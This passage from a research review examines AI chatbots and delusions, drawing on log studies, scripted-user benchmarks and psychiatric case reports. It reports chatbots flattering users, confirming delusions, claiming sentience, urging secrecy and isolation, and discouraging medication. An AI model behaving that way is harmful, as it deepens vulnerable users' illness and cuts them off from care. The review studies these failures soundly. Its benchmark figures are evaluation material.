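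In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. *Speaking to no one* suggests that a chatbot's displays of feeling encourage users to believe it is conscious. The pattern in the logs fits this, although the user had often spoken of love first.

Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to talk romantically.

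### How long each side's influence lasts

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, many of the same researchers used these logs to estimate how users and chatbots influence each other. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then modelled how earlier messages changed the chance that the next one would. For a user's message, the equation is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

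Log-odds express probability on a scale where each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's. Each new delusional message raises the relevant z, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how strongly these influences count. A second equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages.

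This separates how strong an influence is from how long it lasts. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for half of a message's influence to fade, counting only turns by the person or chatbot being influenced. The fourth column follows from the half-lives.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1% | 0.24 |
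| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 8% | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 42% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 44% | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect almost vanished within three turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. These results partly match the experiment by Dohnány and colleagues, in which a simulated user also influenced the chatbot more strongly than the chatbot influenced the user.

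The strongest accumulated influence was the chatbot's influence on itself, which built up because new delusional messages kept arriving before the effect of the old ones had faded. According to the fitted equations, a typical chatbot would endorse a delusion about 7% of the time with no recent delusional messages in the conversation, and about 19% of the time with the average influence of its own earlier messages. The chatbot's average influence on a typical user would raise the user's rate from about 5% to 7%.

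A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text from which it generates the next one, so an early mistake can keep affecting the conversation even if the user drops the subject for a while. Simulations with a fixed level of sycophancy, such as those by Chandra and colleagues, leave out this effect. If the estimates are right, developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

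The analysis shows that chatbot messages help predict what users write next, beyond what the users' own earlier messages predict. This does not prove that the chatbots caused anyone's delusions, because something outside the conversation could produce the same pattern. For example, a user who has slept badly for three nights may introduce a wilder theory that both sides then discuss for the next hour.

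The labelling could also account for some of the apparent short-term influence. The language model labelled each message with the three preceding messages as context, so it may have counted an ambiguous reply such as "yes, exactly" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. Researchers could check this by labelling the messages again without the context.

### Tests with scripted users

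Researchers cannot ethically lead people into delusions to see how a chatbot responds, but they can script the user's side of the conversation. This makes comparisons between chatbots fairer because each one responds to the same kind of user. The tests measure only the chatbot's replies, not changes in a user's beliefs, because no real user takes part.

The simplest tests with scripted users send a chatbot single messages. The psychiatric researcher Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages that suggested psychosis and 79 ordinary ones of similar length and wording. Two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that in the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for replies to the psychotic messages as for replies to the ordinary ones.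 In GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were nine times as high.

The underlying rates may be less drastic than these ratios sound. If 2% of ordinary messages received a poor reply, odds 43 times as high would mean that the free version replied poorly to 47% of the psychotic messages, and odds nine times as high would mean that the newer version did so for 16%.

#### Distress with and without a delusion

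A chatbot might respond badly to a user with a delusion because the user is upset, rather than because of the delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by having a language model play 30 fictional users, each in one version with a delusion and another without. In both versions, the user became steadily more distressed over a conversation of 16 turns.

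Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model, did so in 41%, and three smaller ones did so in between 53% and 61%. The weaker models could notice distress about as well whether or not it came with a delusion, but they were much less likely to direct the user to help when it did. For instance, a model that offered help to someone who mentioned self-harm might praise the same act as meaningful if the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

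The chatbot's failures to refer users for help were associated with its growing acceptance of their premises, not with sympathy for their feelings. This agrees with the persuasion experiments, in which content mattered more than warmth.

The models confirmed fewer delusions when instructed to look for a delusion and then plan how to respond, but not when instructed to assess the user's distress before replying. The models most prone to confirming delusions were also unreliable at spotting them, so instructing them to look for delusions helps them least.

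#### Thirty messages from a man becoming paranoid

Real delusions usually develop over more than 16 turns. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 daily messages from a stressed, isolated man who gradually becomes psychotic. On day 1 he asks whether companies might be tracking his data. By day 10 he asks whether somebody is targeting him personally, and on day 12 he asks whether algorithms have manipulated his coworkers, who all seem to hold the same opinions.

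The coworker question is relevant to tolerance for disagreement. If the chatbot agrees that other people have been manipulated, the user has a reason to dismiss what they say, including any doubts about his theory. The researchers did not score this separately.

Fifteen models received the script, and four psychology students rated the replies. The table shows the day each model first described the man's state as a possible mental health problem.

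| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5: days 21 to 26; Sonnet 4: never | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5: days 3 to 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: day 22 | GPT-5.1 Instant: day 7; GPT-5.1 Thinking: day 14 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro: never | Gemini 3.1 Pro: day 26 |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, also never raised the possibility. The four models that never raised it became more supportive as the man got worse and continued to discuss his suspicions as ordinary questions.

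Models that recognised a problem did not always give the same advice. On 23 to 28 of the 30 days, the three newest Claude models told the man to limit or stop talking to the chatbot. The two GPT-5.1 models never did, and kept presenting themselves as his helper. Advice to step away could help with reality-testing if the person then talks to someone who can check the facts, but it could also leave an isolated person with nobody to talk to.

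Earlier recognition is not necessarily better. On day 3 the man has slept badly after worrying that his devices are watching him, and asks whether corporations can track people closely enough to influence their habits. Many healthy people could send that message. Sterna and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 turned to clinical language too soon, before it had tried to reassure him or help him examine the evidence. They had no comparison script about a man who was only anxious, so they could not measure how often the cautious models raise false alarms.

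The script also stayed the same regardless of what the chatbot wrote. A real person might have been reassured on day 4, or offended on day 3 and gone to a more agreeable chatbot. Each model went through the script only once, so differences of a few days may be due to chance.

### Replaying real conversations with newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used messages from real users instead of fictional ones. Its 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, came from the logs of 18 of the people with delusions. After each user message, a newer chatbot received the conversation so far and generated its own reply, which another language model scored. The researchers then returned to the original transcript for the next turn.

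The table shows how often some of the models behaved in three ways. The researchers chose separate excerpts for each behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Dismissed contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 1.0% |
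| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 6.9% |

The last column is the most relevant to belief revision, because a chatbot that explains away contrary evidence helps the user hold on to a belief. The chatbots in the original logs did this at a rate of 22.4%, and all the models did it less often.

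That comparison exaggerates the newer models' improvement. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, tried again, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies, compared with 85.4% in the original excerpts. Hidden instructions or stored memories in the original product, which the test could not reproduce, may also have contributed to this difference. GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore a fairer baseline for the newer models.

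#### Progress is uneven

OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. Google's larger model improved between versions, while its smaller one got worse. Neither larger models nor those that reasoned for longer before replying were consistently safer. In its reasoning, one Chinese model sometimes justified going along with a delusion by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

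Even GPT-5.4 praised or affirmed the user in 61.7% of its replies to the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Such affirmation may be harmless if the chatbot doesn't also support the false belief. The scores may slightly favour OpenAI's models because GPT-5.1 did the scoring. However, on an earlier set of messages, GPT-5.1 agreed with human raters about as well as Google's model did.

Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions more than twice as often here as it confirmed them in the test by Aquilina and colleagues. The two tests score replies differently, but the type of conversation probably matters too. In the simulated conversations, the model wrote all of the chatbot's replies, whereas the replayed ones contained earlier replies from another chatbot that had often already agreed with the user. The model might never have reached that point with its own replies.

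#### The effect of a longer conversation

The researchers tested the effect of length by giving GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation before each excerpt. Each extra 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and its rate of behaviour that deepened the relationship, such as romantic talk, by about 6 points. Delusional behaviour here includes claims of sentience and mystical themes as well as endorsing delusions. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to the standard excerpts and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

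The increase in the chatbot's delusional behaviour remained after the researchers adjusted for how often its earlier replies had shown it. The length of a conversation therefore seems to weaken a chatbot's safeguards, beyond the effect of giving it more bad examples to continue. This seriously limits short safety tests, because a model that does well on a single message from a stranger may do worse with someone who has confided in it for weeks.

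The tests still differ most from companion use in how much conversation history they include. Moore and colleagues left out the memory features that let a chatbot carry details from one conversation into the next, and their longest histories ran to a few hundred messages. Some of the people whose logs they used had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

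## Case reports, first-hand accounts and hospital records

Doctors can judge whether a patient is psychotic and ask how well they slept, which drugs they took and whether they have a history of mental illness. Chat logs seldom show these details. Doctors' reports cover the most serious outcomes of chatbot use and mostly concern reality-testing, but they also contain some evidence about how patients treated the people who doubted them.

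### A woman looking for her dead brother

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms A. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never had psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy that can include delusions. She had also worked with language models and understood how they function. Her illness developed as follows:

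- After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. Some of her requests were mundane. In others she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".
- During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him. It warned that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."
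- Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.
- Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred.
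- Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered after three days in hospital and decided to use ChatGPT only for work.

Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped Ms A's delusions form. People with psychosis sometimes believe that a television is speaking to them, but ChatGPT, unlike a television, can answer their questions and encourage them. However, the idea of a hidden AI brother seems to have come from Ms A herself, when she was already short of sleep. Sleep loss and stimulants can contribute to psychosis, and antidepressants can set off mania in people prone to it.

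The relapse does little to separate these causes, because the sleep loss, both drugs and the chatbot use all returned together, and she was no longer taking an antipsychotic. But by then ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement, so a chatbot's agreement was probably not necessary for the second episode. It may still have mattered for the first, since a delusion may return more easily than it first forms.

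### A student who thought he could protect Europe

In August 2026, psychiatrists in Denmark published a case with fewer competing explanations. A man in his twenties started using ChatGPT intensively while writing his master's thesis, and developed a severe manic episode over about eight weeks of intense use. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and drank little. He had a girlfriend, friends and a close family.

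| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About three months before admission | He uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that it knew him. |
| The following four weeks | He wrote to it more and more, and came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from new US tariffs. |
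| Eight weeks before admission | On a trip, his family noticed that he was elated, unusually talkative and sleeping less. |
| The last few days | He spent two days roaming the grounds of parliament, and later contacted several leading politicians. |
| In hospital | He became agitated, and doctors sedated him against his will. He kept writing to ChatGPT, which confirmed his beliefs. |
| Fifth day | He left at his own request, with a prescription for an antipsychotic that he never took. |
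| Three weeks after discharge | He had no delusions and knew that he had been psychotic. |
| Seven months after discharge | He had no symptoms and was working full-time. |

The order of events supports the idea that ChatGPT contributed to his illness, since his use intensified about a month before his family noticed a change. ChatGPT also praised his ideas, connected them to world events and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He is certain that he would not have become ill without it. His psychiatrists agree, but concede that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

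But bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no known family history. The student was also under great stress. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. Uploading 200 pages of a diary might itself have been an early sign of mania that his family had not noticed. Lack of sleep is a weaker explanation than in Ms A's case, because his smartwatch generally recorded about eight hours a night.

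His symptoms seemed to ease in hospital while he was still writing to ChatGPT, but he later said he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged. His apparent improvement is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's agreement was not what kept the delusions going.

Seven months is too short a follow-up to rule out bipolar disorder. If he had another manic episode without using a chatbot, ChatGPT might only have hastened an illness he would have developed anyway. Many years without another episode would make a temporary trigger more likely, though that trigger could have been the stress rather than ChatGPT.

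### Cases with more obvious causes

Most other published cases had a more obvious cause than chatbot use. In Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a man in his thirties had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been perfected. GPT-4o told him he might be "a prototype for what's next", but it also advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

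Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed, and he gave its advice as a reason for refusing.

A chatbot can also make a drug seem ineffective. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought online media contained coded messages for him. He had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A support worker found that he spent hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which had agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His chatbot use seems to have become heavy only after the psychosis began, so it probably did not start the illness.

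*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who became manic after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also said she stayed up talking to it for five hours at night, so even a truthful chatbot could have harmed her by keeping her awake.

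Other factors could have contributed to the girl's illness. She probably had a virus, drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorders. She later had a depressive episode and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

The 41-year-old man in Caldwell and Ho (2025), *Machine madness*, likewise had several risk factors. He had previously become psychotic after using drugs, was taking hormone supplements and was hardly sleeping. He developed delusions about AI after using it for long periods at work.

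Journalists have described similar cases, usually with less medical information. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. In press accounts summarised by Aquilina and colleagues, he came to believe he was living in a simulation, and the chatbot advised him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut all social ties. Another person, who had bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, used AI as a mental health aid and was later hospitalised with psychosis.

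### The 185 reports from a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers many more people, but in less detail. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected its reports through a form on the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote the remaining 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report.

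Descriptions consistent with delusions appeared in 102 reports (55.1%). Of these, 46.1% involved a belief that the AI was conscious, more than half involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, and about a third involved persecution. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20.0%. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known.

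The 55.1% is not an estimate of how common delusions are among users, because the form was for people who believed that a chatbot had done harm. The sample would also tend to leave out people who had the same experience but blamed it on drugs or stress, and people still happily convinced that their chatbot was conscious, unless a relative wrote in.

The form's wording may also have influenced the results. It included a direct question to relatives about whether the user had said that the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person", but none about other common themes, such as religion or scientific discoveries. Belief in AI consciousness may therefore appear more dominant than it was.

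Previous illness is probably under-reported, because the form for relatives had no question about past diagnoses. Across all reports, 5.9% mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder and 32.4% mentioned any psychiatric diagnosis. In the users' own accounts, the figures were 8.4% and 54.7%. The reports therefore do not show that most of these people had been mentally healthy.

The raters suspected a first episode of a new mental illness in 44.9% of reports, but they often disagreed (kappa = 0.35). It is hard to judge when an illness began from a short account written months later.

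According to Chandra and colleagues, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, and serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. The 185 reports come from the same organisation, so the two totals probably include some of the same cases.

#### Turning away from people who disagree

Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of the 185 reports and relationship breakdown in 33.0%. Relatives mentioned isolation far more often than users did, perhaps partly because their form included a question about it. They may also have noticed a withdrawal that the user did not.

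Individual cases suggest that a chatbot might contribute to a delusion by distancing the user from the people most likely to question it. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote after he recovered that he had become attached to the chatbot and "started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors". ChatGPT encouraged the Danish student's secrecy, and a chatbot told Torres to cut off everyone he knew.

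These accounts are relevant to tolerance for disagreement, but psychosis often makes people suspicious and leads to family arguments even without a chatbot. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers could compare patients with similar delusions but different chatbot use, and ask their families how the patients respond to being contradicted.

### Searches of hospital records

Hospital records are less affected by selection than cases from the press and support groups, because researchers can search the notes of every patient in a health system. A Danish team searched the notes of 53,974 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The notes of 126 patients contained "ChatGPT", "chatbot" or a common misspelling.

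Two assessors judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The notes of another 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as learning about a diagnosis or easing loneliness. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that mentions of possible harm increased over time.

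Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted these 73 people into three groups:

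- In 28 patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, as far as the raters could tell from the notes. The researchers called this "AI psychosis".
- Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not mention that they had used a chatbot.
- The remaining 17 had used AI in a neutral way, for instance to look up recipes.

The 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI-associated psychosis amount to about 13 per 100,000 people in mental health care, and the 11 Danish patients with delusions to about 20 per 100,000. These rates are fairly close given how differently the two teams selected cases. Both are rates among all patients in care, not among chatbot users or people with psychosis. The rate among people with psychosis would be much higher. If 5% of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychotic disorder, for example, the 28 cases would amount to about 260 per 100,000 patients with such a disorder.

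Bergson and colleagues say that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures for possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages). The similarity is probably a coincidence. OpenAI estimated how many users show such signs in a week, whether or not ChatGPT played any part. Over more than three years, the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose notes linked chatbot use to worsening psychosis.

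#### Patients in a first episode

Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Chatbots can supply answers at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people whose psychosis is just starting are confused by their experiences and "hungry for answers".

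This explanation is plausible, but the groups were small, and part of the difference could come from how the cases were documented. Psychiatrists tend to take a more detailed history when someone first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to discover and record a harmful chatbot habit in those patients.

People having a first psychotic episode may also have had earlier mental health problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Only three patients had no history of medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had taken it.

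#### Why records may undercount

Hospital records contain only what patients mention and clinicians write down. The Danish student told emergency staff that he had developed some of his ideas with ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. His psychiatrists did not learn how large a part the chatbot had played until months later, after he read a newspaper article about such cases and contacted the journalist.

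Hospital records miss the many people with delusions who never see a psychiatrist or who go to a hospital outside the study. The Danish search would also have missed notes that named Replika or Character.AI without using the word "chatbot".

Records can overcount too. A clinician who has read about "AI psychosis" may attribute an episode to ChatGPT when sleep loss or cannabis was more important. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes a survey in which 77% of US psychologists said their patients used AI. With use this common, many people who become psychotic will have talked to a chatbot beforehand by coincidence. Undercounting still seems to be the larger problem, because neither hospital system asked every patient about chatbots.

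#### The timing of GPT-4o

Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but say their study cannot establish causation.

The period after the release made up 23 of the study's 40 months, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have occurred then if cases had been spread evenly. Cases were about 4.5 times as frequent per month after the release as before. But OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and more than 900 million in February 2026, so growth in use alone could explain the rise. Clinicians had also become more likely to ask about chatbots, because the press began covering such cases widely in 2025.

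ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, and those patients may have used different versions. The update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic came in April 2025, almost a year after the model's release in May 2024, so the release date is the wrong dividing line for testing the update's effect.

The dates in the 185 support-group reports fit the update better. In the 86 reports with a date, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. However, in April ChatGPT also began to remember details across conversations, and the Human Line Project opened its form in August, when people were most likely to report recent events. A better test would check whether monthly cases per million users rose after the update and fell after OpenAI withdrew it.

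### Whether chatbots can start a psychosis

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette that the wave of patients he had expected after reading press reports never came (*What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*). The Vanderbilt researchers, by contrast, searched the records because they had seen more patients with delusions about AI.

Both impressions could be accurate. At Vanderbilt's rate, a clinic with 5,000 patients would expect less than one case in the 40-month period, while Vanderbilt saw about two every three months. A small increase across a population would also be hard to notice. In a city of a million people, roughly 250 might develop psychosis for the first time in a typical year, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by 16. The lack of a wave is therefore evidence against a large effect, but 12 extra cases a year would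 go unnoticed.

Torous and two colleagues proposed four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. Bergson and colleagues used them to classify their patients.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over time | 0 |
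| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Torous gives a British case from 2021 as an example of a chatbot as co-author. A teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his idea of himself as an assassin. The roles can overlap. Ms A's chatbot was the object of one of her delusions and also helped her develop the story about her brother.

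The Vanderbilt results suggest that chatbots worsen existing symptoms more often than they trigger new ones, but the definitions explain part of the difference. Few of these patients could have counted as previously healthy, since nearly all had taken psychiatric medication. At least seven of the 18 patients in the amplifier group were in a first psychotic episode. For them, the raters had to decide from the notes whether symptoms had started before their chatbot use, which is difficult when psychosis develops gradually.

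Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report on Ms A, suggests that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he gives the example of a patient who showers a lot when manic, although the showers do not cause the mania. A chatbot might also make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would set off psychosis in someone with no vulnerability at all, but says nobody knows for sure.

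Pierre and colleagues take a similar view. They consider Ms A's case evidence that new psychosis can emerge during immersive chatbot use, but list other factors that could have caused it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned of chatbot-related delusions in 2023 and helped write up the student's case, goes further. He regards the student's case as support for the view that chatbots can cause severe delusions even in people with little predisposition.

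Their disagreement is partly about what counts as vulnerability. After someone becomes psychotic, others can always claim that the person had a hidden predisposition, and no case report can disprove this. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure risk factors such as family history and earlier unusual experiences in a large group of healthy people, then see who became ill.

Even proof that a patient was already vulnerable would not show whether a chatbot caused the illness. Suppose a woman with a family history of bipolar disorder becomes ill after using a chatbot. If she would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot caused her illness, even if it would not have made her neighbour ill. If she would have become ill a month later anyway, the chatbot only changed the timing.

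Sarma's research group is inviting patients at the University of California, San Francisco, to share their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. The logs could show whether signs of illness appear before chatbot use increases. Sleep data from a phone or watch would help show whether insomnia began before or after the long nights with the chatbot.

### A new condition or a new theme

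In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) give arguments for and against making AI-associated psychosis a diagnosis, but do not reach a conclusion. This question is separate from whether chatbots cause the psychosis.

A diagnosis could prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition for counting cases, and put pressure on developers. Au Yeung and colleagues compare such a diagnosis to gaming disorder, which drew more attention to problematic gaming after it entered the diagnostic manuals.

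They also argue that reported cases look different from long-term psychotic disorders. Delusions are prominent, but hallucinations and disorganised speech are uncommon. Someone with schizophrenia may feel that an outside force is controlling their thoughts against their will, whereas people in the reported cases often welcome the chatbot's direction. They withdraw from other people but seek intense contact with the chatbot.

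This pattern comes from press accounts and case reports, so it may reflect which stories get published. It also resembles mania, in which grandiose delusions are common. The Danish student, Shah and Morrin's patient and the 13-year-old girl were all manic, and Ms A may have been. The Vanderbilt patients' diagnoses varied widely, including schizophrenia (seven patients), bipolar disorder (seven) and unspecified psychosis (eight), which makes a single new illness less likely.

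Another argument against a new diagnosis, made in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), is that delusions have always borrowed from the technology of their time. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use support this, since they show that AI can be the theme of a delusion that no chatbot has encouraged. But the argument does not explain cases in which a chatbot did encourage the delusion.

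Au Yeung and colleagues add that a label could stigmatise people and distract from other harms. As an example of such harms, Sarma describes a patient with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT about her aches 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible and reassuring, but the repetition may worsen her anxiety. A label could also change how people understand themselves, and someone might first learn from a chatbot that they have "AI psychosis".

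Clinicians could record chatbot use as a possible contributing factor, as they already do with cannabis or bereavement. This would provide many of the practical benefits of a new diagnosis without creating one, and would let researchers count cases without deciding in advance what caused them.

### Recovery

Most patients in the published cases recovered from their delusions or improved within weeks or months. Shah and Morrin's patient got better over several weeks in two hospitals, although he stopped taking his antipsychotic during the second stay. The girl's mania cleared in three weeks of treatment at home. The 19-year-old's conviction weakened over about three months, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him about medication.

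Some people still had problems after their initial recovery. Ms A relapsed, the girl became depressed two months after her mania, and the Danish student still struggled with self-doubt three months after leaving hospital.

Outcomes look worse in the 185 reports, of which only eight mentioned recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms. But most gave no clear outcome, and people may report harm while it is happening and not write again when it is over. Published cases probably overstate recovery, because patients who have recovered are better able to agree to publication. Bergson and colleagues did not report how their patients fared.

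It is also unclear how much giving up the chatbot helps. Shah and Morrin's patient was sleeping again, had stopped taking drugs and was receiving treatment when his access was restricted. The 19-year-old cut back on chatbot use when he switched to antipsychotic injections, and his stability closely followed how reliably he had them. The Danish student improved without antipsychotics, but his case report does not make clear whether or when he stopped using ChatGPT.

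Some patients eventually took evidence against their beliefs seriously. After recovering, Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into a different chatbot, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. The contrast made him think about how much safeguards matter. Trying a second chatbot might help some people question the first, but it could also lead them to keep looking until one agrees with them.

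### What clinicians advise

Psychiatrists on both sides of the dispute largely agree that clinicians should ask about chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues propose taking a "technological history" that covers which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and at what time of night. The clinician would also ask whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious, whether its answers have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops using it. With the patient's consent, the clinician could read the conversations.

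Sarma's group is developing a screening questionnaire. It combines standard questions about addiction, such as whether people have tried and failed to stop, with questions about preferring the chatbot to friends and believing it over human experts. Sarma says no single answer is necessarily a problem, but that a combination may be.

Arguing with a patient about whether a trusted chatbot is right may only make the clinician seem like another opponent. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas instead talked with the 19-year-old about his relationship with Noah and told him that its advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. They explained how such programs work and agreed with him that he would delete his chat history, turn off the memory feature, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks and go to a support group in person.

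Sheffield similarly recommends acknowledging what patients are going through, so that they begin to rely on clinicians and family to make sense of it. Shah and Morrin's patient had a stricter plan, recorded in his notes as "no ChatGPT", and he agreed to continue it when he went home.

Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another severe mental illness to be cautious about using chatbots at all. This is reasonable for someone who has already had delusions, but a ban could deprive an isolated patient of company or useful information, which some of the Danish patients seemed to get from chatbots. All of this advice comes from clinical experience and treatments for related problems. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some patients to a plan for limiting chatbot use alongside their usual treatment, then comparing relapses, sleep and contact with other people.
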